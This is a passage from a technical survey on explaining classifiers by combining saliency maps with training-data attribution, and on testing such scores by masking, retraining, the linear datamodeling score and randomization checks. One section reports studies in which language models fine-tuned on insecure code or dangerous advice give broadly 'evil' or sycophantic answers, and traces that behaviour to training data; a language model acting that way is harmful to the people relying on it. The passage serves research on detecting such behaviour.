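Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied the idea to text classifiers based on BERT. They ranked training examples either by relative influence, computed for the last layer only, or by Euclidean similarity, meaning how close two inputs are in the model's internal representation. They then used three ways to get from the ranking to words:

- **Heatmap.** Show the user the most and least influential examples, with each word coloured by its gradient score.
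- **Token count.** Take the highest-scoring word from each of the top and bottom 10% of training examples, and list the words that come up most often.
- **Discriminator.** Train a simple classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain, and list the words with the largest weights.

They tested the last two on the film-review shortcut, numerical ratings such as "8/10". The model trained on 5,000 reviews, and all 100 test reviews contained a rating. To confirm that the model used the ratings, they edited them. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions, and replacing it with the worst score in positive reviews and the best in negative ones flipped 38%. The table gives the share of test reviews for which a number from 1 to 10 appeared among a method's top five words:

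| Examples searched | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Discriminator | All words weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test review itself | 64% | 78% | – | – |
| Training reviews, by relative influence | 98% | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| Training reviews, by Euclidean similarity | 84% | 53% | 99% | – |

Random words scored 1.7%. Relative influence alone scored zero partly because of how the test was designed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in an influential review the same importance, so the list would have consisted of the most common words, such as "the", rather than a rating that occurs once in a review. A person reading the same reviews might well have noticed the ratings.

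The best result, 99%, comes from ranking the reviews by Euclidean similarity and counting their words with the discriminator. This uses no feature attribution, so it isn't evidence that feature scores and example scores work well together. Integrated Gradients finds more ratings than the plain gradient in the test reviews, but fewer when combined with either example ranking. If feature scores and example scores reflected the same cause, the better feature-attribution method should give the better combination.

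The hit rates are also less informative than they look. A saliency map's five words come from one review, while the token count's five come from about 1,000. Counting over that many reviews averages out a lot of noise, but the resulting words may hardly change from one test review to the next. If they were identical for all 100, the hit rate could only be 0% or 100%, and 98% would mean little more than that one set of five words included a number. Running the same count on 1,000 random training reviews would show whether the influence ranking contributes anything, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report such a control.

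A faithful explanation also doesn't have to put the rating in the top five every time, since even a contradictory rating left 62% of predictions unchanged. The test measures how well a method finds a known shortcut rather than how well it explains each prediction.

### Overlapping words

The second experiment concerned lexical overlap, the shortcut that Han and colleagues had looked for in their inference model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 MNLI pairs and explained its predictions for HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailment. A saliency map of a HANS pair can't easily reveal this shortcut, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Only some words in a training pair occur in both sentences, so the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring word was one of these.

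A random word was one 16.7% of the time. With Euclidean similarity, the figure was 71.6% for the gradient and 80.9% for Integrated Gradients, but with relative influence it fell to 37.9% and 39.5%.

Much of this probably comes from which pairs the rankings select. Relative influence with all words weighted equally scores 32.0%, about 70% of the way from the random figure to the combined ones, so finding the right word within the pair adds little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no equal-weight figure for Euclidean similarity, which makes its higher scores hard to interpret. The training pairs most similar to a HANS pair are likely to have a lot of overlap between their own two sentences, and if those sentences are identical, any highlighted word counts as a hit.

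### Nine students

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a small user study. They planted words in film reviews so that the words predicted the label in training but not in the test set. The planted words were neutral adjectives such as "cinematic", common first names, or pronouns. Nine graduate students looked at ten misclassified reviews for each explanation method, tried out their own inputs on the model, and guessed which words it had wrongly learned to use:

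| Explanation | Planted words identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency map (Integrated Gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most participants who saw only the influential reviews gave up early. This fits the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which influential images didn't lead people to rate a defective model lower than a normal one. The large gap between plain and highlighted reviews is good evidence that people need help to see what influential examples have in common.

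The 15-point gap between the saliency map and the combination is much weaker evidence. With nine participants and a random pairing of methods with types of planted word, it could easily be chance. People also tried more inputs with the combination, which may explain some of its advantage. No one saw the saliency map and the influential reviews side by side, so the study can't show whether joining the scores is better than giving people both.

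### Regions of training images

Bacha and George adapted the method to images. They ranked training images by gradient cosine and used the gradient of that score as the map:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\cos\big(g_{\text{test}},\,g_i\big).$$

They smoothed it with SmoothGrad, averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the training image. Gradient cosine is closely related to the relative influence that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used. As damping grows, the Hessian has less effect on relative influence, until the two methods rank training images in the same order.

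A training image can have a different map for each test image. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog". Bacha and George present this as evidence that the explanation is specific to the test image. But the label changed along with the test image, and an ordinary class-specific map such as Grad-CAM would probably show the same pattern without using a test image. A better check would use two test images with the same label, such as a dog photographed from the front and one from behind.

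Their quantitative test does compare the map with a measured effect. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and kept back the rest. For each of 50 test images they chose the 20 held-out images with the highest gradient cosine. They then kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each held-out image, replaced the others with the average colour, took one gradient step on the result, and measured the change in loss on the test image. For comparison they did the same with random pixels. A negative number means that the step helped:

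| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Highest-scoring pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The difference is statistically significant up to 60% of pixels but not at 70%, where the 95% interval runs from −0.057 to +0.016. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all 1,000 image pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 50 test images.

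Oddly, keeping the best 10% of pixels helps more than keeping the best 20% or 50%. A likely reason is that an image with 90% of its pixels replaced is nearly blank, so the step mostly teaches the network to predict the image's label, which will often be the test image's label too. The comparison with random pixels controls for the label, which is the same in both versions, but not for the arrangement of the pixels. High-scoring pixels in a smoothed map probably sit close together and may show a recognizable piece of an object, while random ones look like noise. A harder test would be to keep the pixels selected by an ordinary saliency map of the held-out image, which would show whether the link to the test image matters.

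Bacha and George describe the experiment as retraining in their introduction, but it is a single training step on images that the network had not trained on. It therefore measures which pixels would help the network in its next step and doesn't show which pixels shaped the network during its original training. Gradient cosine also estimates the effect of one small step, so the experiment tests the pixel scores against the kind of effect they are meant to estimate.

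### Two maps from one sum

In these methods, the ranking and the map are separate ingredients, and a user can replace either one. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *DualXDA*, instead derive everything from one sum. They keep the network up to its last layer and replace that layer with a support-vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to score the correct class of every training example at least 1 higher than any other class. The theory of support-vector machines guarantees that the weights for class $c$ are a weighted sum of the training examples' representations $h_i$:

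$$w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic}\,h_i.$$

The score for class $c$ on a test input is therefore a sum over training examples, in which example $i$ contributes $\lambda_{ic}\,h_i^{\top}h_{\text{test}}$. These contributions have the same form as the representer scores of Yeh and colleagues, but $\lambda_{ic}$ is exactly zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a sufficient margin, so the list of influential examples can be short. In one setting, 0.1% of the training images accounted for practically all of the attribution.

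The next step traces each training example's contribution back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature-attribution method that divides a score among the units of each layer in turn while keeping the total roughly constant. Tracing it once to the pixels of the test image and once to those of the training image gives two maps for each pair of images. Adding up the test-image maps over all training examples gives approximately the ordinary relevance map of the test image.

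This resembles the table for the ridge model, in which the same entries added up to feature scores one way and example scores the other. Because both explanations are totals of the same entries, they can't conflict, so one can't be used to check the other. The two sets of maps will be consistent with each other even if the support-vector machine misrepresents the original last layer or relevance propagation misrepresents the earlier layers. Yolcu and colleagues did check the replacement layer and found that its outputs and predictions were very similar to the original's.

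The method can explain a puzzling saliency map. A network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the relevance map showed the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". Splitting the map by training example suggested why. Training images of wolves with clearly visible faces contributed positive scores for the snout, but images of some foxes with similar faces contributed strongly negative scores that outweighed them. Neither an ordinary saliency map nor a list of training images would have shown this. Yolcu and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining without the foxes.

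They did run a test much like Han and colleagues' word deletion, using a handwritten 2 as the test image. Three of the five most influential training images had a similar upper loop, and the other two did not. Erasing the loop from the test image reduced the scores of those three by about 67% and of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base instead reduced the scores of the three by about 60% and of the other two by about 70%. The changes go in the direction the maps predict, but the differences are modest and come from one digit.

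Yolcu and colleagues tested the example scores in a large-scale evaluation, but they support the pixel maps only with case studies. The evaluation compared nine methods on seven measures, using three image datasets. Their method had the best average rank on a dataset of animal photographs, the second best on CIFAR-10 and the fourth best on handwritten digits. It explained each prediction in 0.2 to 4 milliseconds, at least 4,000 times faster than the fastest version of influence functions. On the animal photographs, it got a perfect score for finding training images with a planted shortcut, while representer scores reached only 0.2 and the other methods failed almost completely.

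### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the other end of the calculation. They argue that influence on a single test example favours training examples with similar wording, even if the user cares about something more general, such as whether a language model gives harmful advice. They therefore replace the test loss with the model's activation along a direction $v$ at some layer, chosen because it represents a concept. With $a(x)$ for the activations at that layer, the rate at which the concept's activation rises when training example $i$ gets more weight is

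$$-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The formula still needs a test input, but it measures the effect on one property of the model's response instead of on the exact words.

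The experiments used generative language models, not classifiers. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the training examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

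For evil answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In other settings, faster methods sometimes did better. One of them, the Vector Filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. However, it sometimes failed when the training data looked very different from the test questions, as with wrong answers to school maths problems.

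On a real collection of conversations, the Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, 67, and an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the full dataset. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better when more than 10% was kept.

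For three of the four harmful datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45. Both methods use the same Hessian and training gradients, so the difference comes from what they measure influence on. A training-data explanation therefore depends heavily on the quantity it is meant to explain, even before anyone compares it with a saliency map.

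Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features active in them and summed each group's influence. For a question about revenge, influence functions ranked features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while Concept Influence favored features about slavery and conspiracy theories. They report that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but the ratio means little because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation. The features also came from a different language model than the one they fine-tuned. If a whole example's influence counts toward every feature active in it, a common but irrelevant feature can rank high, much as common words did when all words had equal weight.

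For a classifier, Concept Influence covers only half of what a user wants to know. By the chain rule, an example's influence on the output $f$ is

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\times\big(\text{influence of the example on } a_j\big),$$

plus a part that comes from parameters after the chosen layer. The first factor is a feature attribution for hidden unit $j$, and the second is Concept Influence with that unit as the concept. Leaving out the first factor can mislead. In Clark and colleagues' balanced models, for example, a watermark direction might lead to the training images that taught the network to detect watermarks, although the watermark said nothing about whether the animal was a cat or a dog. Multiplying the two factors would give a combined explanation in which each remains visible.

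### Does joining the scores settle a disagreement?

When two explanations conflict, a combined method gives a single answer, which may hide the conflict. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that training-feature attribution inherits the known problems of both methods it combines. In Bacha and George's work, influence functions selected atypical training images, and a map drawn over one of these images would still highlight something. With a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into square patches, their maps showed a grid of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. The grid comes from how the network processes images, not from anything in the training data.

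A combined method can also succeed when its ingredients disagree. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier to detect offensive tweets, and listed the six words or punctuation marks that mattered most in misclassified tweets, leaving out terms from a lexicon of hate speech. They made one list from saliency maps of the test tweets and another from training-feature attribution. To check the lists, they hid each item in the test tweets and counted how many predictions flipped:

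| Word or mark | Saliency maps | Training-feature attribution | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | | ✓ | 33.3% |
| you | ✓ | ✓ | 13.6% |
| the | ✓ | | 12.7% |
| is | | ✓ | 12.5% |
| full stop | ✓ | | 12.1% |
| colon | ✓ | | 11.1% |
| @ | ✓ | ✓ | 10.5% |
| ! | | ✓ | 7.6% |
| & | ✓ | | 7.1% |
| trash | | ✓ | 5.0% |

Only "you" and "@" are on both lists, but hiding any of the ten items flips more predictions than hiding a random word, which flips 1.8%. Both lists therefore identify items that affect the model, even though they differ. This check covers only the test tweets, so it doesn't show that the model learned to use these items from the training tweets that the ranking selected. A user looking for unwanted behavior in the classifier would learn more from both lists than from either alone, because the saliency maps missed "white", the word with the largest effect, and training-feature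 attribution missed the full stop and the colon.

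## Testing the scores by removal and retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked their two lists of words by hiding each word in the test tweets and counting how many predictions flipped. This measures the effect of changing an input, which is what a saliency map is meant to describe. Training-data attribution is meant to describe the effect of changing the training set, so it needs a different experiment. Both kinds of experiment test faithfulness, which is how closely the scores match the measured effect of changing the features or training examples being scored.

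### Masking parts of the input

Most tests of feature attribution use deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, the experimenter replaces an input's highest-scoring features with a filler, such as black pixels or noise, a few at a time, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. For insertion, the experimenter starts from pure filler and restores the highest-scoring features first. Write $x^{-q}$ for the input after the top fraction $q$ of its features has gone, and $x^{+q}$ for the filler with only that fraction restored. The two scores are the areas under the curves:

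$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(x^{-q})\,dq, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p(x^{+q})\,dq.$$

A good ranking gives a small deletion area, because the probability drops sharply early on, and a large insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) changes 5% of the tokens at each step and tracks how often the prediction flips, so a large deletion area is good in that test.

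The main weakness of these tests is that a half-masked image is unlike anything in the training set, so a drop in probability may come from the missing pixels or from the unfamiliar input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the fillers that remove information most effectively also push the image out of the training distribution fastest. Insertion starts with an image far outside that distribution, so it favours methods that bring the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a model can even be highly confident about completely black inputs.

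Zhang, Li and colleagues' networks with hand-set weights show how much this matters. The networks count the pixels of certain colours, so the relevant pixels are known. In one version, Zhang and colleagues added units that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count at random, to imitate a trained network's behaviour on unseen data. They ranked the attribution methods by each masking test and by agreement with the truly relevant pixels, then correlated the two rankings:

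| Masking test | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Network ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of features and checks whether the sum of their scores matches the change in output. It did best in both versions. Insertion gave almost no information about which methods were right when the disturbance was present. Part of the remaining gap may come from the measure used for comparison, which rewards a method for covering the relevant pixels but doesn't require it to rank them.

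Masking tests also favour methods that work by masking. *Faithfulness Evaluation* notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by the effect of setting it to zero, should in theory be the upper bound if the test tracks changes in probability, because both measure the same thing. Conversely, a method may do badly because it defines an absent feature differently from the test. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) used random numbers as filler for absent features and found that SHAP had a lower average insertion score than a random ranking. The low score could reflect a fault in SHAP or a mismatch between the filler and how SHAP defines an absent feature.

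### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which avoids testing a network on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The experimenter computes feature scores for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring share of pixels in each, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The original experiments trained five networks for each combination of scoring method and share of pixels. A large drop in accuracy means that the scoring method found pixels with information about the label.

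*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on what remained. When Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation selected the pixels, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM selected did reduce accuracy.

Integrated Gradients may still have been right about the original network despite this result. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on ratings such as "8/10", and the reviews also contain a row of stars. A faithful saliency map highlights the rating. After the experimenter removes every rating, the new model learns to use the stars and does just as well, so the faithful map fails the test. The 2018 paper acknowledges both causes of this problem, that the retrained model isn't the one the scores explained and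 that another feature may hold the same information.

ROAR also favours smooth maps, because scattered pixels are easier to fill in from their neighbours than a solid block is. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* smoothed the maps of its own method, the results became similar to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone, because the trends partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation. The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels with three repeats, and therefore left out ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

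ROAR retrains the model but doesn't test training-data attribution, because it alters every training image without removing any, and it measures average accuracy rather than the cause of a single prediction.

### Removing training examples

The direct way to test an example's training-data score is to remove the example, retrain the model, and compare the change in output with the score. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and removing one example among 50,000 usually changes the output so little that differences between random seeds can easily hide the effect. Experimenters therefore often remove a group of top-ranked examples, as Han and colleagues did with a tenth of their training set, and compare the result with removing examples at random.

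Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this test to parts of training examples using *Bergson*, a software library for training-data attribution. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model and scored every token of the training text by its influence on a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. But each score measures influence on the whole set of questions, and a method can find text relevant to all of them without explaining the model's answer to any one.

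A check that needs less computation is to mislabel some training examples on purpose and see whether a method ranks them near the top. The ranking is usually by each example's influence on its own loss. This involves no test input, so success is only weak evidence that the method can explain a particular prediction. Park and colleagues also object that the results of such tasks may depend too much on the tasks' details.

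*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods for language models on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts to the text that supports them. No method did best on all three, and simple alternatives that don't measure influence, such as a language model used as a classifier, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. In the toxicity task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The attribution methods did much worse when the harmless examples included safe refusals of toxic requests, apparently because they were finding text that resembled the unsafe examples, whether or not it taught the model to behave unsafely. An attribution method with the same weakness, applied to a classifier, would rank as influential examples that share the salient word but didn't cause the prediction.

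### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues wanted a test that isn't tied to a task, so they proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test input, it works like this:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f_j$ on the test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, $g_j = \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
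4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $f_j$ and the $g_j$, which compares only their rank orders.

A method's LDS is the average over many test inputs. A score of 1 means the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the experimenter trains on four subsets of two examples each:

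| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The differences between predicted and true ranks are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\times 2}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.8.$$

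With only four subsets this could easily be luck. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models.

LDS uses ranks, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the subsets are all the same size. If we add 1 to each score above, D goes from −0.2 to 0.8 and appears to support the prediction, but the LDS is still 0.8. A high LDS therefore doesn't establish the sign of any score. This matters for comparisons with signed saliency maps, which often test whether a word and the training examples that contain it push the prediction in the same direction.

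### What a sum of scores leaves out

Step 3 assumes that examples contribute independently. The four copies in the ridge model violated this assumption, since each removal had a larger effect than the one before. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method that computes one score per example and reuses it for every subset will predict the same contribution from that example, whatever else is in the training set.

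Such scores can't distinguish training examples that duplicate each other from examples that work only together. Suppose the output is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. If either of two examples is enough for the right answer, each adds 1 only when the other is absent. If both are required, each adds 1 only when the other is present. The Shapley value averages an example's contribution with and without the other, so it is one half in both cases. But removing one example has no effect in the first case and changes the output from 1 to 0 in the second.

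Heidari and colleagues' alternative uses retraining results to learn how groups of training examples combine. It fits a tensor model, which is a compact form of the full table of subsets and outcomes. They tested it on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, designed to contain strong interactions. The task required two facts, and any of three interchangeable groups could teach each one. With results from 1,024 of the roughly 17 million possible subsets, the linear model's prediction error was 0.669 and the best tensor model's was 0.071. When they fine-tuned a text classifier on news articles, their best model's error in estimating Shapley values was only slightly lower than the linear model's, 0.33 against 0.36, and simpler nonlinear models did better with other numbers of subsets. They fitted all these models directly to retraining results and did not test influence functions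 or TRAK, so the experiments show a limit of adding up scores but don't measure how much it reduces those two methods' accuracy.

Random subsets also rarely leave out every example with a certain feature, which is the case that matters most for a shortcut. If each subset leaves out a random 1% of a large training set, the chance that it leaves out all four copies of a given example is about one in 100 million. A method can therefore have a nearly perfect LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing every example with that feature.

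### Current accuracy

In 2023, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels, which need thousands of retrained models, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Newer methods are much more accurate. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the exact slope of the output with respect to each training example's weight. They save the states of a training run, then work backward from the last step, adding up the effect of each example's weight on the output through each step. When they removed a random 1% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25.

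Part of that gap may arise because the two methods predict different things. Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one specific model would have turned out with the same initialization and data order. TRAK predicts the average outcome across training runs, so it can't predict changes peculiar to one run.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more training data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and got 0.91 after removing 1% of the images and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, both figures were above 0.99.

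Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, another small language model, with 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it computes | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The exact slope, through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | An approximate slope, with training divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | An influence function at the final parameters, with a simplified Hessian | 0.26 |
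| TrackStar | An influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

They advise users to choose the method closest to MAGIC that their resources allow. MAGIC requires access to the whole training run, and each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, which is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the total time grows with every further image.

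Sharing the computation among test inputs reduces the work but makes the scores less accurate. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tried two ways of explaining 500 images with 100 backward passes. One recovered the full table of influences with a relative error of 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. The other had a much larger error, 0.78, but a better LDS, 0.45. Two tests of the same training-data scores can therefore rank methods differently, in this case because the error depends mostly on the few images with very large influences, while LDS counts every image equally.

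Most of the training-data rankings in earlier sections came from influence functions or gradient similarity. If those methods predict the results of retraining as poorly on BERT classifiers as they do here, a mismatch between a ranking and a saliency map may often come from errors in the ranking.

### Passing both tests and still disagreeing

Deletion and insertion change only the input, while leave-one-out retraining and LDS change only the training set. A feature-attribution method can therefore pass its tests whatever scores a data-attribution method gives, and vice versa, so better scores would not remove every disagreement between them.

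In the ridge model with four copies, gradient times input and exact leave-one-out scores both pass their tests perfectly, but a user still sees one decisive feature and no decisive training example.

LDS commonly uses a new random seed for each retrained model, which creates a further mismatch because a saliency map describes one network, not an average over many. If half of all training runs produce a network that relies on objects at the edge of an image and half produce one that relies on objects in the centre, scores fitted to the average may describe neither. Fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, makes the two explanations refer to the same model.

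### Testing one feature from both sides

A fairer test of whether the explanations agree would start from a candidate feature, such as a hospital tag or a word, and change both the input and the training set. Write $F(x, D)$ for the output on input $x$ of a model trained on data $D$. Let $x'$ be the test input with the feature masked, and $D'$ the training set after removing the examples that contain the feature or editing it out of them. The experiment needs four outputs. For the ridge model with the single informative example and the test input $(1,1)$, they are:

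| Training set | Test input as it is | Second feature masked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Without the informative example | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Masking lowers the complete model's output by 0.8 and has no effect on the retrained model. The informative example is therefore what taught the model to use this feature. A single number captures this, the part of the masking effect that disappears with the training examples:

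$$J = \big[F(x,D)-F(x',D)\big] - \big[F(x,D')-F(x',D')\big].$$

Here $J = 0.8 - 0 = 0.8$. If we remove only one of the four copies, the retrained model's output is 1.65 without masking and 0.9 with it, so $J = 0.8 - 0.75 = 0.05$. The experimenter has to change all the examples that carry the feature, or redundancy will hide the connection.

Different patterns of effects have different implications for the two attributions:

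| Masking, original model | Retraining, input unmasked | Masking, retrained model | Likely explanation | What faithful scores would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | None | The model learned to use the feature from these examples | Salient feature, influential examples |
| Large | None | Large | The model uses the feature but learned it elsewhere, for instance in pretraining | Salient feature, uninfluential examples |
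| Large | None | None | The model used the feature, but after retraining another one takes its place | Salient feature, little effect of removal |
| None | Large | None | The examples matter for some other reason | Feature not salient, influential examples |
| None | Varies | Large | The examples taught the model to disregard the feature | Feature not salient, influence may go either way |
| None | None | None | The feature plays no part | Neither |

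A saliency map and a ranking of training examples should agree only in the first and last rows. In the other rows they should differ, and a combined method that made them match would be misleading. The last row also covers the case in which both explanations point to a harmless watermark. Both would then be wrong, and the four outputs would show the error.

If the feature is missing from the test input, the experimenter should add it instead of masking it. For Bacha and George's misclassified sheep, adding a red square should change the original network's answer to "sheep" and have no effect on a network trained without squares. These results would confirm that the squares in the training set caused the error.

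Editing training examples is usually better than removing them. Removing every tagged X-ray may also remove most of one age group, which would itself change the output. Painting over the tags leaves the labels and the rest of the images intact. If removal has a large effect and editing has none, the examples matter because of their other content. Where editing is impractical, as with a word the sentence needs to make sense, a suitable control is to remove the same number of examples with the same labels but without the feature. Masking the test input also needs a control, such as masking a patch of the same size elsewhere.

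The experimenter can then compare the sizes of the effects with the scores. The sum of the signed feature scores over the tag should match the fall in output from masking if the baseline is the same as the filler. The sum of the influence scores over the tagged training images should match the change after retraining if the method weights whole examples and the experiment removes them. Neither set of scores includes $J$. An influence method can estimate $J$ by scoring the same training examples for the masked and unmasked inputs and subtracting, but the estimate is subject to the errors of linear extrapolation. In the ridge model, the estimate is 0.16, a fifth of the true value.

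The experiment takes a moderate amount of computation. Masking needs only a few extra predictions, and the same retrained models can be used for every test input with the same feature. Training on the original, edited and control sets with five seeds each takes 15 runs, far fewer than LDS or ROAR. At the speeds that Ilyas and Engstrom report for CIFAR-10, those runs would take about an hour on one graphics card. But each new candidate feature needs its own edited training set, and someone has to suggest the feature first. For a classifier built on a pretrained model such as BERT, the experimenter can usually edit only the fine-tuning data, so the second row of the table would show that the model learned the feature elsewhere, but not where.

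## Randomization tests and what they rule out

Randomization tests require less computation than masking and retraining, but they are designed to show less. The experimenter replaces the model's learned weights, or the labels it learned from, with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation can't depend on what the model learned. Comparisons need this check because two explanations can agree with each other even when neither depends on the model.

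### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, who was also first author on the later X-ray experiments, introduced the tests with Gilmer and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They noticed that an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some saliency maps of a photograph, although it uses no model or training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the classifier has found the bird, even if the map would show the same outline for any classifier.

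The random-weights test re-initializes a network from the output layer down, one block at a time, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages, the last of which left no learned weights. The test was also run on single layers, keeping the rest intact. The random-labels test trains a network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right, then compares its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only have memorized its training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

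They measured similarity in four ways: the rank correlation between pixel scores with their signs, the same correlation with absolute values, the structural similarity index, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. These were the main results:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
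| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail.

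Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are harder to classify because the result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. As soon as the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high. To see why, suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (one) and the rest are black (zero), and multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The black pixels score zero both times. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is 0.98, because the white pixels outrank the black ones in both. The signed correlation is zero, because a white pixel is equally likely to rank above or below the black ones. An unsigned map of a handwritten digit therefore looks like the digit regardless of what the network has learned.

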